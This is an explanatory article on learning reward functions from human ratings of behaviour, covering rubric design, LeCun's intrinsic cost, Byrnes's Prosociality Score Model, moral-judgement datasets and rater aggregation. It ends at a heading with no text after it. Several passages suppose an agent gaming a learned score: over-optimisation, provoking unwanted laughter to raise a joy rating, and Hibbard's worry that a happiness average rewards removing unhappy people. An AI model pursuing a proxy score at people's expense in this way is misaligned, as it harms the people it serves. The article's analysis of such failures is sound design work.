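# Learning reward functions from human labels of observed behaviour

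## What does it mean to learn a reward from labels of observed behaviour?

Learning a reward function from human labels gives an artificial agent a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. People watch recordings of behaviour, or read descriptions of it, and answer a fixed list of questions about it. A neural network learns to predict their answers. Its output becomes part of the quantity the agent optimises, so the agent tends to choose behaviour that people would rate highly.

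An agent here is any system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot, a chess program, or a language model that operates a computer. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in a given situation. A reward function assigns a number to each situation or stretch of behaviour, and the agent acts to make that number large. A cost function is a reward function with the sign reversed, so smaller is better. Control engineers mostly use costs, and people who work on games mostly use rewards. The choice makes no substantive difference, except that a reward needs its sign flipped before it is used in a system designed to minimise costs.

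For some tasks the reward is easy to write. A chess program, for example, gets a point for winning. It is harder to write a reward for a household robot that should be considerate to the people in the room, because no sensor measures consideration. The intended value is what the designers want the score to track, such as people's welfare or decent conduct. Learning a reward from human ratings of behaviour assumes that the ratings follow the intended value closely enough.

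### How a score guides an agent

One route is reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts its policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. This is harder when rewards are delayed. The result of a game is known only at the end, so the algorithm must work backwards to decide which moves deserve the credit, as the computer scientists Yann LeCun and James Manyika explain in *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation. Many agents therefore contain a critic, a component that learns to predict future reward or cost from the present situation, before the outcome is known.

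The other route is planning, which requires a world model: a system that takes the current state of the world and an action the agent might perform, and predicts the state that would follow. LeCun gave roughly that definition in a lecture of April 2026, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). The planning cycle itself appears in detail in LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, a position paper that he wrote while he was Meta's chief AI scientist. The agent estimates the current state, s[0]. It proposes a sequence of actions, and the world model predicts the states s[1], s[2] and so on up to s[T] that those actions would bring about. A cost function C gives each predicted state a number, and the sum over the sequence is the cost of the plan:

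F = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

The agent then alters the actions to lower F, and repeats the prediction and scoring until it has a plan with a low F. It carries out only the first action or the first few, observes the world again, and starts over. Engineers call this model-predictive control.

LeCun illustrates the difference with a car. A self-driving system may need thousands of reinforcement learning trials to discover that taking a bend too fast ends badly, whereas a driver who understands physics foresees the skid. He has since come to favour planning more strongly. His lecture slides, *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), advise researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning, except to correct the world model or the critic when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted. The two approaches can also be combined by training a policy to imitate the plans, so that it can later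 act without planning.

A learned reward function can be used in both reinforcement learning and planning. Reinforcement learning usually uses it to score things that have already happened, while planning uses it to score predicted futures. Planning also uses it very often. For example, a planner that looks 20 steps ahead and revises its plan 100 times computes 2,000 scores before it moves.

### Demonstrations, comparisons and labels

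If nobody can write the reward function, it has to be learned from other information that people provide. Methods differ in what that information is.

A person can demonstrate behaviour instead of rating it, as when a skilled driver records a drive. LeCun distinguishes two uses of such demonstrations. A policy can copy the expert's actions directly, without a reward function. Alternatively, an algorithm can search for an objective that the expert's behaviour appears to optimise and give that objective to the agent, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. This reward is only inferred, and different objectives can explain the same behaviour. For example, a driver who slows before a bend may be protecting the passengers or the tyres. Demonstrations also require somebody who can do the task well.

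A person can instead compare things the agent has produced. For example, a chatbot writes two answers to the same request, a person picks the better one, and a network learns to score the preferred answer above the other. This is the common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train language models. The person does not need to be able to write a good answer or say how good either one is. However, comparisons show only which of two outputs is better, not whether either is good, because adding the same amount to every score would leave every comparison unchanged.

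Observers look at one recording of behaviour at a time and answer set questions about it, such as how much joy the people in a picture show, from 1 to 10. They do not perform the task themselves or choose between outputs. Each answer scores a named quality on a scale, so a designer can decide afterwards how much weight to give joy relative to pain. The behaviour can come from anyone, including people who have never heard of the agent. However, somebody has to choose the questions, and observers can judge only from outward behaviour.

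The boundaries between these methods are loose. Raters can label recordings of an agent just as they label recordings of people, and they can compare two clips of human behaviour as easily as two chatbot answers. Even the standard example is not always described as a comparison. In his conversation with Manyika, LeCun describes human feedback as people marking single outputs good or not good, which is a two-valued label.

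LeCun lists four ways to specify an agent's behaviour: program it explicitly, define an objective and let the agent find actions that satisfy it, train a policy to copy an expert, or infer an objective from an expert. Observers' labels are not on the list, but they fit most naturally under the second, as a way to supply the objective when designers can recognise the quality they want but cannot define it.

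### From rubric to objective term

The method runs in five steps.

1. Designers write a rubric, meaning the questions, scales and instructions that the raters will follow. Each question in it is an item.
2. Raters watch or read clips and record their answers. A clip is whatever unit the designers show them: a video frame, a short video or a text description. A label is one rater's answer to one item about one clip, so 1,000 clips, five items and three raters make 15,000 labels.
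3. The designers combine the labels, first across raters and then across items, until each clip has a single number. This is aggregation. In the example it turns 15,000 labels into 5,000 item scores and then into 1,000 clip scores.
4. A neural network, the scorer, learns to predict the number from the clip. This is supervised learning: the network sees a clip, produces a guess, and the training algorithm adjusts the network's weights to bring the guess closer to the raters' number. Afterwards it can score clips that nobody has labelled. If those clips come from situations unlike the ones in the training data, there is a distribution shift, and the scorer's accuracy on the old clips is no guarantee for the new ones.
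5. The scorer's output enters the agent's objective as an objective term, one of several quantities that the designers add together or impose as limits. If the agent pushes the learned score so high that the score rises while the intended value falls, the result is over-optimisation.

Between the last two steps, the designers may freeze the scorer, so its weights no longer change once the agent starts to use it. After the second step, the scorer replaces the raters unless someone goes back to them for more labels. It works faster than any panel of people could, but its scores still don't account for anything the rubric left out.

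### Hibbard's machines that recognise happiness

Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed a version of this idea in a magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), before the networks that would now carry it out existed. He rejected Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics because laws are always ambiguous and need judgement to apply, and he worried about a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes. Since learning needs a set of values to reinforce one behaviour over another, he proposed giving machines values instead of laws.

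In Hibbard's proposal, engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They then hard-wire what these machines have learned into more complex machines as innate values, so that human happiness reinforces the complex machines' behaviour and unhappiness discourages it. Hibbard added that the machines could also learn to predict future happiness and use the predictions as values, along with measures of quality of life such as health and wealth. In the terms set out above, the simple machine is a scorer and the hard-wiring freezes it. Hibbard gives no rubric in the column and does not say who would tell the simple machine which faces are happy.

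Hibbard gave warnings that also apply to later work. Rewarding a single number such as average human happiness might reinforce behaviour that caused the deaths of unhappy people, because their deaths would raise the average. He wanted the reward modelled on a mother's love for her children, in which each child counts separately. He thought it dangerous to give machines any values in their own interest. He also thought it risky to make them want human company, since people sometimes want to be left alone, and suggested rewarding them when people want the machines' company.

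### LeCun's intrinsic cost

Two decades later the same arrangement turned up as one module in a design for a whole agent. LeCun's 2022 paper describes an architecture with parts for perception, prediction, memory and action, and a cost module that drives all of it. The module's output is a single number, which LeCun calls energy and glosses as the agent's "discomfort". It has two parts:

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

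Here s is the state of the world, IC is the intrinsic cost and TC is the trainable cost, or critic, which learns to predict future values of IC. The intrinsic cost is in turn a weighted sum of separate drives:

IC(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + uₖICₖ(s)

LeCun requires the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the agent's behaviour does not drift. Neither learning nor outside modification can change its drives, but a separate module, the configurator, can change the weights u from task to task. He likens the intrinsic cost to the amygdala, a brain structure involved in emotion, and writes that its design "determines the nature of the agent's behavior".

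The paper suggests several drives. Some concern the machine's own condition, such as excessive force on its limbs, dangerous heat or a low battery, which LeCun compares to pain and hunger. Others help it learn, such as curiosity or, in a robot with legs, a drive to stand up. Social drives would lower the agent's cost when it interacts with people, perceives joy in people nearby or is praised by them, and raise it when they are in pain. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a preview from four months earlier, had mentioned only damage to the agent, breaches of hard-coded constraints and wasted energy.

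The paper leaves open how to build a social drive. Unlike a low battery, which shows up as a voltage reading, joy in a nearby person can't be read directly from a sensor. A module that responds to joy must therefore contain something that can recognise it, and that recogniser has to be designed or learned. LeCun gives this only a few sentence fragments. Meta AI's preview lists parts of the architecture that still needed definition, including how to train the critic and how to construct the configurator, but it does not list the intrinsic cost. The lecture notes *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) complicate this a little, because they attribute the influence of culture, norms and other people to changes in the critic, which is the part that learns.

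Later versions changed the vocabulary more than the content. *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) splits the objective into a task objective, which measures how far the agent is from its goal, and "guardrail" objectives, which LeCun defines as immutable terms that ensure safety. Crest Africa reported that in August 2025 he named "submission to humans" and "empathy" as essential safeguards, alongside simpler rules such as not running people over. His April 2026 slides still show the guardrails as boxes in diagrams but don't explain how to make one.

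### The Prosociality Score Model

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, found the social drives too vague to assess, so he wrote down the most concrete version he could think of in order to criticise it. He called its central component the Prosociality Score Model (Byrnes, 2023, *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*).

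The design starts with a robot that has a camera and a microphone. At this early stage, the robot may just flail around at random. Byrnes sends its video to crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online (he mentions Amazon's Mechanical Turk). They rate individual frames from 1 to 10 on each of five items. He took the items from LeCun's text and follows it closely.

| Item for the raters | Weight | Wording in LeCun's paper |
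|---|---|---|
| "Am I interacting with humans?" | positive | "interacting with humans to motivate social behavior" |
| "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?" | positive | "perceiving joy in nearby humans to motivate empathy" |
| "Am I in the company of humans?" | positive | "seeking the company of humans" |
| "Is a human praising me right now?" | positive | "praises from them rewarding" |
| "Is a human in pain right now?" | negative | "finding their pain unpleasant" |

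The "I" in these questions is the robot, so raters answer from its viewpoint about the scene in front of its camera. They don't judge whether the robot did anything good or bad. Two of the items reward the robot for human company, in much the way Hibbard had advised against.

A weighted average then turns the five answers into one score per frame. Writing x₁ to x₅ for the answers in the order of the table and w₁ to w₅ for the sizes of the weights, the score is

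S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ − w₅x₅

Byrnes gives no values for the weights, so suppose each is 0.2. A frame in which the robot hands a cup to a cheerful person might get 9, 8, 10, 2 and 1, for a score of 5.6. If the person has just burnt a hand, joy might drop to 1 and pain rise to 9, which lowers the score to 2.6. An empty room, with 1 on every item, scores 0.6. With equal weights, the frame with a person in pain scores higher than the empty room, which is presumably not what was meant by empathy. Some other weights would reverse that order.

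Supervised learning on the scored frames produces a network that can score any video frame. Byrnes freezes its weights to meet LeCun's requirement of immutability and places it inside the intrinsic cost module, where its output joins the terms for pain, curiosity and the rest. The module outputs a cost, so the score's sign must be reversed, which Byrnes leaves implicit. Situations that the network scores as sociable and happy then have a low cost for the robot, other things being equal.

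The Prosociality Score Model is Byrnes's guess at what LeCun "might have in mind". Byrnes acknowledges that LeCun may say he meant nothing of the sort, and offers to revise his criticism if so. Byrnes built no prototype, and he concludes that the design would not produce an agent with prosocial motives. The design is therefore a poor guide to LeCun's intentions and provides no evidence about how well a trained scorer performs. It is useful because it fills in every step from rubric to objective term, simply enough that readers can inspect each choice.

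The reconstruction differs from LeCun's paper in what the intrinsic cost takes as input. In the paper, the input is the perception module's representation of the state of the world, or a future state predicted by the world model, rather than raw video. Both are lists of numbers internal to the machine. When a commenter pointed out the difference under the essay, Byrnes replied that he had noticed it but left it out to avoid pursuing every possible reading of the paper.

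A planner needs scores for futures that no camera has filmed. It could turn each predicted future into video for the scorer to evaluate, but LeCun insists that world models should not be video generators. Without video, the scorer would have to learn from the machine's internal states, perhaps by pairing each rater's answer with the machine's state when it recorded the frame. Byrnes suspected that this would make labelling much harder, because an internal state may also reflect which aspect of a scene the machine is attending to. He gave the example of a person who feels physically well but is psychologically distressed. The right label would depend on which of these facts the machine was representing at that moment, which a rater can't tell from the frame.

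## What should raters be asked, and about what?

Byrnes gives his imagined raters only five short questions and a scale from 1 to 10. They must decide how close "nearby" is, whose joy counts when one person laughs and another cries, and what a 1 means. Raters will decide differently, so the scorer learns a blend of their decisions, and the agent pursues that blend. Designers can settle most of these points beforehand through their choice of clip, question, context, scale and answer format.

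### The clip

Single video frames are quick to rate and give the agent a score for every moment, but they lack movement and sound. An open mouth could be part of a laugh, a yawn or a scream, and a rater cannot hear praise.

In a user study in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024), people rated simulated robots from videos one to two seconds long. A video that short can show whether a robot is running, but probably not whether a joke amused somebody or hurt them. A whole episode shows how things turned out, but one label then covers everything in it. If a robot spills a drink, apologises and cleans up, and a rater gives the episode a 6, nobody can tell from the 6 which moments raised the score and which lowered it. The scorer has to learn that from many other episodes.

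Text costs less to collect than video and can cover events that nobody has filmed. It can also include facts that a camera would miss. One written scenario in ETHICS, a dataset of moral judgements, reads "She got too much change from the clerk and knowingly left". The word "knowingly" makes her dishonest, but a video might not show whether she had noticed the extra change. The writer has already interpreted the scene, and a robot with a camera would have to do this itself before it could use a scorer trained on such sentences.

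Descriptions also lose detail. Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, studied how people judge the similarity of short social videos. Captions left out some of the information people used, and video models could learn part of what was missing.

### What the question is about

Raters can judge an act, the motive behind it, its outcome or how somebody feels about it. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 text examples in five parts. Each part draws on a different ethical tradition, so what is being judged varies between them.

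| Part of ETHICS | What the label records | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator clearly should not have done the act | 21,000 scenarios |
| Virtue | Whether the character shows a given trait, such as honesty | 40,000 scenario and trait pairs |
| Duty | Whether an excuse for refusing a request, or a duty said to follow from a role, is reasonable | 25,000 examples |
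| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | 27,000 examples |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two scenarios is more pleasant for the person in it | 23,000 pairs |

In one of the virtue scenarios, Eric sees someone running for a lift and holds the door with his foot. If raters judge the act, an agent learns to hold doors, even when nobody benefits. If they judge the outcome, it learns to get people into lifts by any method that works. If they judge how the runner feels, it learns to make people look pleased, whether or not they catch the lift. Motive seems closest to what designers usually mean by good conduct, but raters can only infer it, and they would have to do so for a machine whose reasons for acting may be nothing like a person's.

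None of Byrnes's items is about what the robot did, so a robot that merely enters a cheerful party could score as well as one that has just comforted somebody. Adding an item such as "Did the robot help?" would change that, but raters would then have to judge cause and effect from a few seconds of video.

### One question or several

If designers ask raters one overall question, such as "How well did the robot behave?", each rater decides privately how to weigh kindness against honesty or safety. Asking about each quality separately lets the designers choose the weights.

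Separate questions can distinguish moral judgement from social pressure. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) asked crowd workers whether an action was good or bad, how many people would agree, whether it was legal and how much cultural pressure surrounded it. The answers were often correlated, since people mostly feel pressure not to do what they consider bad. But some morally neutral actions were under strong pressure, and some clearly good or bad ones were left to individual choice. A single question about acceptability would combine moral judgement with cultural pressure, and an agent trained on the answers could treat a breach of convention as a moral wrong.

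Each extra item adds another set of labels that designers must pay for. It also increases the risk of the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a clip influences their answers to all the specific questions. A rater who likes a cheerful scene may rate both joy and praise highly, although nobody in it has praised anyone. Ratings for items that should be separate then become nearly the same, and a weighted sum counts the same impression several times. Designers can reduce the effect by giving each item to different raters, or by having a rater finish one item for all the clips before starting the next.

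### Context, anchors and the number of points

More context usually makes a rating fairer. For example, a rater may judge a push differently after learning that a car was coming. But the scorer needs the same context as the raters. If raters watch ten seconds of video and the scorer receives only the last frame, two identical frames can have opposite labels, and the scorer can do no better than average them.

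Hendrycks and colleagues instead told raters to assume that the text contained everything relevant. "I broke into a building" therefore counts as wrong in ETHICS, even though a firefighter might have good reason to do it. This keeps labels consistent, but a scorer trained on them has little chance to learn the exceptions.

Anchors are the written descriptions attached to points on a scale. Forbes and colleagues gave each point on their five-point scale of social judgement a description and an example. "Very bad" meant spiteful, malicious or insulting, as in slashing tyres. "Very good" meant generous, self-sacrificing or perhaps heroic, as in buying groceries for a neighbour short of money. Without anchors, one rater may keep the top mark for heroism while another gives it for ordinary good manners. Anchors also affect how far the agent will go for a higher score, because if the top of a helpfulness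 scale describes heroism, an agent that gives ordinary help can still score higher.

The best number of classes is less clear. In one test by White and colleagues, a member of the research team rated a simulated running robot on scales of two to eight classes, with three runs for each. The agent learned better with three to seven classes than with two or eight. When the team used simulated raters instead, more classes helped with one robot and hurt with another. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), eight participants chose how many classes to use, and their choices ranged from 4 to 12. Some put only one clip in certain classes, so raters may not make full use of a long scale.

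### Ratings, comparisons, best-worst choices and sketches

Answer formats differ in how much information a single answer can convey. A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when yes and no are equally likely. An answer with k equally likely values carries log₂ k bits. The figures below are upper limits, because raters make mistakes and use some answers more than others.

| Format | Possible answers | Upper limit per answer |
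|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| Better of two clips | 2 | 1 bit |
| Best and worst of four clips | 12 | 3.6 bits |
| Odd one out of three clips | 3 | 1.6 bits |

Ratings are the only format in the table that can record that every clip was bad, but they also depend on how each person uses the scale. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, point out that one rater may give a 7 where another gives an 8, and that many raters prefer one region of the scale, often the middle (central tendency). When designers add items together, an item whose ratings stay in a narrow range has less effect on the total. If joy ratings range from 1 to 10 and the item has a weight of 0.2, joy can move the total by 1.8 points. If raters keep their pain ratings between 4 and 6, pain can move it by only 0.4 at the same weight. The agent then has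 less reason to avoid pain than the designers intended.

Raters' use of a scale can also drift over time. *You are an expert annotator* (2024) notes that people may reinterpret part of a scale after seeing more examples. Kiritchenko and Mohammad had workers rate 180 words and phrases twice, from minutes to days apart, on a nine-point scale of negative to positive feeling. Workers gave a different number the second time in 37% of cases, and those answers differed by 1.27 points on average. Longer gaps produced more inconsistency. In a dataset that takes weeks to label, the same behaviour could therefore get a different reward depending on when someone rated it. Shuffling the clips and repeating some of them would at least reveal the drift.

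Comparisons don't use a rating scale, so raters cannot disagree about what a 7 means, but raters have trouble when the two options are similarly good. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, showed each pair of videos of a simulated walker to 50 people, who could choose either video, call a tie or answer "cannot tell". Agents trained on the crowd's answers did about as well as agents trained on answers computed from the task's true reward until the last round of labelling, after which the crowd-trained agents fell behind. The researchers concluded that people find comparisons harder once the behaviour gets close to the target.

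Their first round also isolated the effect of the question by showing participants the same 200 pairs of videos three times and asking which video was the better example, once each for standing, walking and running. At most 27 of the 200 pairs in any round got a majority of "cannot tell" answers, so the researchers lost fairly little data by offering that option.

Ratings look faster than comparisons. The 20 participants in White and colleagues' study gave 14.03 ratings a minute but only 8.7 comparisons. They also found comparing more demanding and more discouraging, although they liked the two formats equally. The speed figures somewhat overstate the advantage of ratings. Participants had only two rating classes, so a rating carried at most one bit, the same as a comparison. Each comparison also involved two clips, so participants got through more clips a minute when comparing (17.4) than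 when rating (14.03). A ten-point scale might well be slower to use. Kharyal and colleagues' participants, who chose longer scales, still reported a low workload, averaging 2.05 out of 7.

In best-worst scaling, a rater sees several clips, usually four, and picks the one with the most of some quality and the one with the least. If A is best and D is worst, then A beats B, C and D, and both B and C beat D. As *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) spells out, that settles five of the six possible pairs and leaves only B against C. Each clip's score is

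s = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) / times shown

A clip that raters see 80 times, choosing it as best 40 times and as worst 8 times, scores 0.4.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst choices with ratings on 3,207 words and short phrases, collecting the same number of answers in each format. They split the answers at random into two halves, scored the terms from each half and checked how well the two rankings matched. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst choices and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst choices reached 0.95 with about 30% as many answers as ratings. The gap was far larger for positive phrases containing a negative word, such as "nothing wrong", where the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst choices and 0.17 for ratings.

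Human conduct is often awkward in the same way, which favours the format. But the experiment counted answers, not time, and watching four five-second clips takes twenty seconds, much longer than reading four phrases. Raters also judged only one quality, so the experiment could not reveal a halo effect. Best-worst scores, like comparisons, are only relative. Every "best" comes with a "worst", so the scores centre on zero even if every clip in the set shows cruelty. Before using them as a reward, designers would need some other way to decide where acceptable conduct begins.

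Reward sketching produces the most labels per minute. Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, had people move through a video of a robot arm and draw a curve from 0 to 1 showing its progress towards a goal, such as stacking a green block on a red one. A band at the top marked success. One person could label hundreds of frames a minute this way. The team gathered 2,680 sketched episodes for three tasks, with up to 200 frames each. That is as many as 536,000 frame labels, but neighbouring frames look so alike that the labels contain much less information than the same number of independent ones.

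Raters agreed well on which moments within an episode were better, but not on the overall height of the curves. Cabi and colleagues therefore trained the scorer mainly on how moments ranked within an episode and on whether a frame reached the success band. They warn that sketching suits some tasks poorly, including those where speed matters and those that repeat in cycles, such as walking. Considerate behaviour may be another poor fit. A rater could draw a curve for how happy somebody looks during a conversation, but a conversation has no clear end state, such as a finished stack of blocks, to measure progress against.

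### How datasets of human conduct posed the question

The easiest way to get labels is to find behaviour that somebody has already judged. *Goofus and Gallant* is a comic strip in the American children's magazine *Highlights*, in which Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. In *Learning Norms from Stories*, Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues (2019) took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the characters' names with pronouns. Without asking raters any questions, they labelled everything Gallant did as normative, meaning in line with social expectations, and everything Goofus did as non-normative. When 20 people later classified sentences from the strip, they matched the labels 81.8% of the time. Some of the mismatch may be because they saw the sentences without the drawings or the contrast between the two boys.

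Frazier and colleagues did use raters for two further collections, with five rating each sentence. One collection came from *Plotto*, a book of plot ideas for writers, and the other from summaries of science fiction. The team told raters to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context, and to judge science fiction by the standards of the fictional world. Asking about surprise brings in a different question from whether the behaviour is wrong, since forging a friend's signature is wrong but hardly surprising in a crime story. The team discarded sentences on which raters disagreed too much, which left 555 of 900 from *Plotto* and 445 of 800 from science fiction.

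In much of ETHICS, the person who wrote an example also supplied its label. Workers wrote one scenario in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and a similar one in which the narrator does not. Five other workers then labelled each scenario, and Hendrycks and colleagues kept those on which at least four agreed. They took the longer moral scenarios from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong, and kept those with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement. For pleasantness, workers ranked scenarios from the viewpoint of a typical American. They ranked scenarios instead of rating them because similar ones are hard to separate on a coarse numerical scale.

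English-speaking workers in India later relabelled the short moral examples, and their majority answer matched the original label 93.9% of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that many of the disagreements came from unfamiliar idioms. Agreement was high partly because the team had avoided divisive topics and removed the examples that people disagreed about.

*Social Chemistry 101* uses the same Reddit forum but not its votes. Forbes and colleagues collected 104,000 one-sentence situations from that forum, another forum, an advice column and a set of short stories. Workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb in response, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am". They then answered questions about each rule and the action in it. The question on legality began "Where you live, how legal is the action", and the one on pressure was about how much "you (or those you know)" feel. Of the 137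 workers, 89% were white and 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years.

The item on good and bad is unusual because workers recorded the opinion already in the rule, not their own opinion of the action. In a separate item, they estimated how many people would share that opinion, from under 1% to over 90%. A controversial rule can therefore keep its label and still be marked as controversial. A scorer trained on the first item alone lacks this information, so the agent treats a fringe opinion like a universal one.

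To study how answers varied, Forbes and colleagues had 50 workers label each of 400 rules, and found small links between the answers and the workers' traits, such as gender and education. The public dataset omits those traits. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025), which reuses the 400 rules, relied on information that the dataset's creators supplied on request.

Delphi, a model that answers moral questions in words, learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, which holds 1.7 million judgements, according to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). The judgements come from *Social Chemistry 101*, the commonsense part of ETHICS and two other collections, one of moral stories and one of social biases. The researchers used the crowd workers' judgements unchanged, although the labels answer different questions. An ETHICS label records that an act was clearly wrong, while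 a *Social Chemistry* label may record somebody else's opinion of it. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) makes the more basic objection that even a model that fits the data perfectly would only reproduce what a poll of the original labellers would have found.

Garcia and Isik asked people to compare social scenes rather than judge them morally. They showed 245 people three videos at a time, drawn from 250 three-second clips of two people interacting, and asked them to "focus on what the people are doing and choose the odd-one-out". The dataset, first posted in 2025, contains 49,484 such choices. Each choice marks the other two clips as more alike, so the full set shows which social scenes people group together.

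The map may place two fights side by side, and likewise two hugs, but the choices don't indicate which pair an agent should prefer, so designers would still need value labels for some of the clips. The data are also noisier than the word ratings. For the 50 clips that the researchers held back for testing, the agreement between two halves of the data was equivalent to a correlation of about 0.46. Those clips had only 368 sets of three, covering about half the possible pairs, so sparse data may explain part of the noise.

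### Rewriting one item

The choices are easier to see in a single item. Byrnes's version is "Are nearby humans experiencing joy?", answered from 1 to 10 for one frame. A more careful version might use five-second clips with sound. Software would draw an outline around one living person within three metres of the robot, and each such person would get a separate clip. Raters would then see this:

> Watch the whole clip. During the last two seconds, how much joy does the outlined person show in face, voice and movement?
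>
> - 1: no sign of joy; the person seems neutral or upset
> - 4: a slight or brief smile, or a pleased tone of voice
> - 7: a broad smile or a laugh
> - 10: laughing, cheering or beaming almost throughout
> - Cannot tell: the face and voice are hidden, or too unclear to judge

Asking about one specified person tells raters whom to judge when a scene shows one person laughing and another crying, and it excludes happy faces on a television. A scene with several people then gets several ratings, which designers must combine. Adding the ratings favours scenes with more people, while averaging them brings back Hibbard's worry that removing an unhappy person would raise the score.

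The time window shows whether someone went from laughing to crying or from crying to laughing, and the three seconds before it show what led to the reaction. The scorer now needs five seconds of video and sound instead of one frame, and so does any planner that scores predicted futures. Joy still counts in full even if the person regrets it an hour later.

With anchors, raters no longer have to imagine what a 1 means, and they have a description to return to when their standards drift. But the lowest anchor covers both boredom and grief, so the rubric still needs its item on pain. The highest anchor favours expressive people. Someone who enjoys an evening quietly may never be rated above 4, and an agent could raise its score by provoking laughter when the person would prefer a calm conversation. The new wording covers only what the person shows, and whether visible joy indicates real joy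 is a separate problem.

The "cannot tell" option stops raters from guessing a 5 for somebody whose back is turned. But the missing answers will cluster in dark rooms, among people who cover their faces, and wherever the robot has a poor view. A trained scorer still outputs a number for those scenes, so designers must decide what it should be. They must also choose a score for an empty room, which in the original version scored 1 for joy, the same as a room full of miserable people.

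## How are many answers combined into one number?

Designers first combine labels across raters, so they must decide what to do when people answer the same question differently. They then combine the results across items, where they must decide how much joy makes up for a given amount of pain.

### The mean and the median

Suppose five raters score the pain of a person in a clip as 1, 1, 1, 2 and 9. The mean is 2.8, and the median, or middle answer, is 1. The median is the better summary if the 9 was a slip, but it ignores the most useful answer if the fifth rater noticed a wince that the others missed. The mean takes that answer into account, but it also lets one careless rater shift the result.

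Some raters are harsher than others on every clip. Designers can estimate each rater's usual offset and subtract it. *StARS* (Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues, 2026) includes such offsets in a model that predicts how appropriate people will find a robot's actions. The correction works only if raters' clips overlap or are similar on average, because otherwise a harsh rater looks the same as one who happened to get bad clips.

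### Estimating who is reliable

Raters also differ in how often they are wrong. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each rater's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. They were working on a medical problem in which several doctors had taken histories from the same patients and recorded different things.

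The model assumes that every clip has one true answer, and that each rater has a fixed probability of giving each possible answer when a particular answer is true. The designers don't know the true answers or the raters' error rates, so the algorithm starts with a guess at the true answers. It uses that guess to estimate each rater's error rates, uses those rates to work out which answers are probably true, and repeats the two steps to improve both estimates.

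Imagine that three raters have said whether anyone is in pain in each of seven clips.

| Clip | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | no | no | no | no |
| 5 | no | no | yes | no |
| 6 | no | yes | no | no |
| 7 | yes | no | no | no |

The algorithm first treats the majority's answers as true and then estimates the error rates. On the three clips with pain, A was right every time, while B and C each missed one. On the four clips without pain, each rater raised one false alarm.

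Next it uses these rates to recalculate the probability of pain in every clip. For clip 7 it takes the share of clips with and without pain, and multiplies each by the probabilities of the three answers that the raters gave:

pain: 3/7 × 1 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 0.048

no pain: 4/7 × 1/4 × 3/4 × 3/4 = 0.080

The probability of pain is 0.048 divided by the sum of the two, or about 0.37. The algorithm then estimates the error rates again, counting clip 7 as 0.37 of a clip with pain and 0.63 of a clip without. The estimated reliability of all three raters falls, but it falls more for B and C than for A, so their "no" on clip 7 counts for less. The probability of pain in clip 7 rises to 0.46 in the second round and passes 0.5 in the fourth, which overturns the majority's "no". This happens because A agreed with the majority on every other clip, while B and C each went against it twice.

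Seven clips are far too few in practice. A never missed pain in the first round, so the algorithm sets A's chance of missing it to zero, and no later evidence can raise the probability of pain above zero for a clip that A marked "no". *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (Passonneau and Carpenter, 2014) avoids such zeros by adding a small fraction to each count. It also gives an example in which the model disagrees with the majority vote. Two raters choose category 1 and a third chooses category 2, yet category 1 gets a probability of only 0.11, because category 1 is rare and the third rater seldom misses it. A rater who answers at random has no effect on the result, but one with a steady bias can still be informative because the model learns to allow for the bias.

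The method is poorly suited to a scale from 1 to 10. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) explains that the method treats the points as unordered categories, so it doesn't assume that 7 is closer to 8 than to 1. For K categories, it also has to estimate K(K − 1) error rates per rater, or 90 for a ten-point scale. A rater who has labelled only 100 clips provides just 100 answers from which to estimate those 90 rates.

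Assuming one true answer is a bigger problem for questions about conduct. If some raters find a robot's teasing humiliating and most find it friendly, the model assigns the first group a higher error rate and gives their answers less weight on other clips too.

### What low agreement can mean

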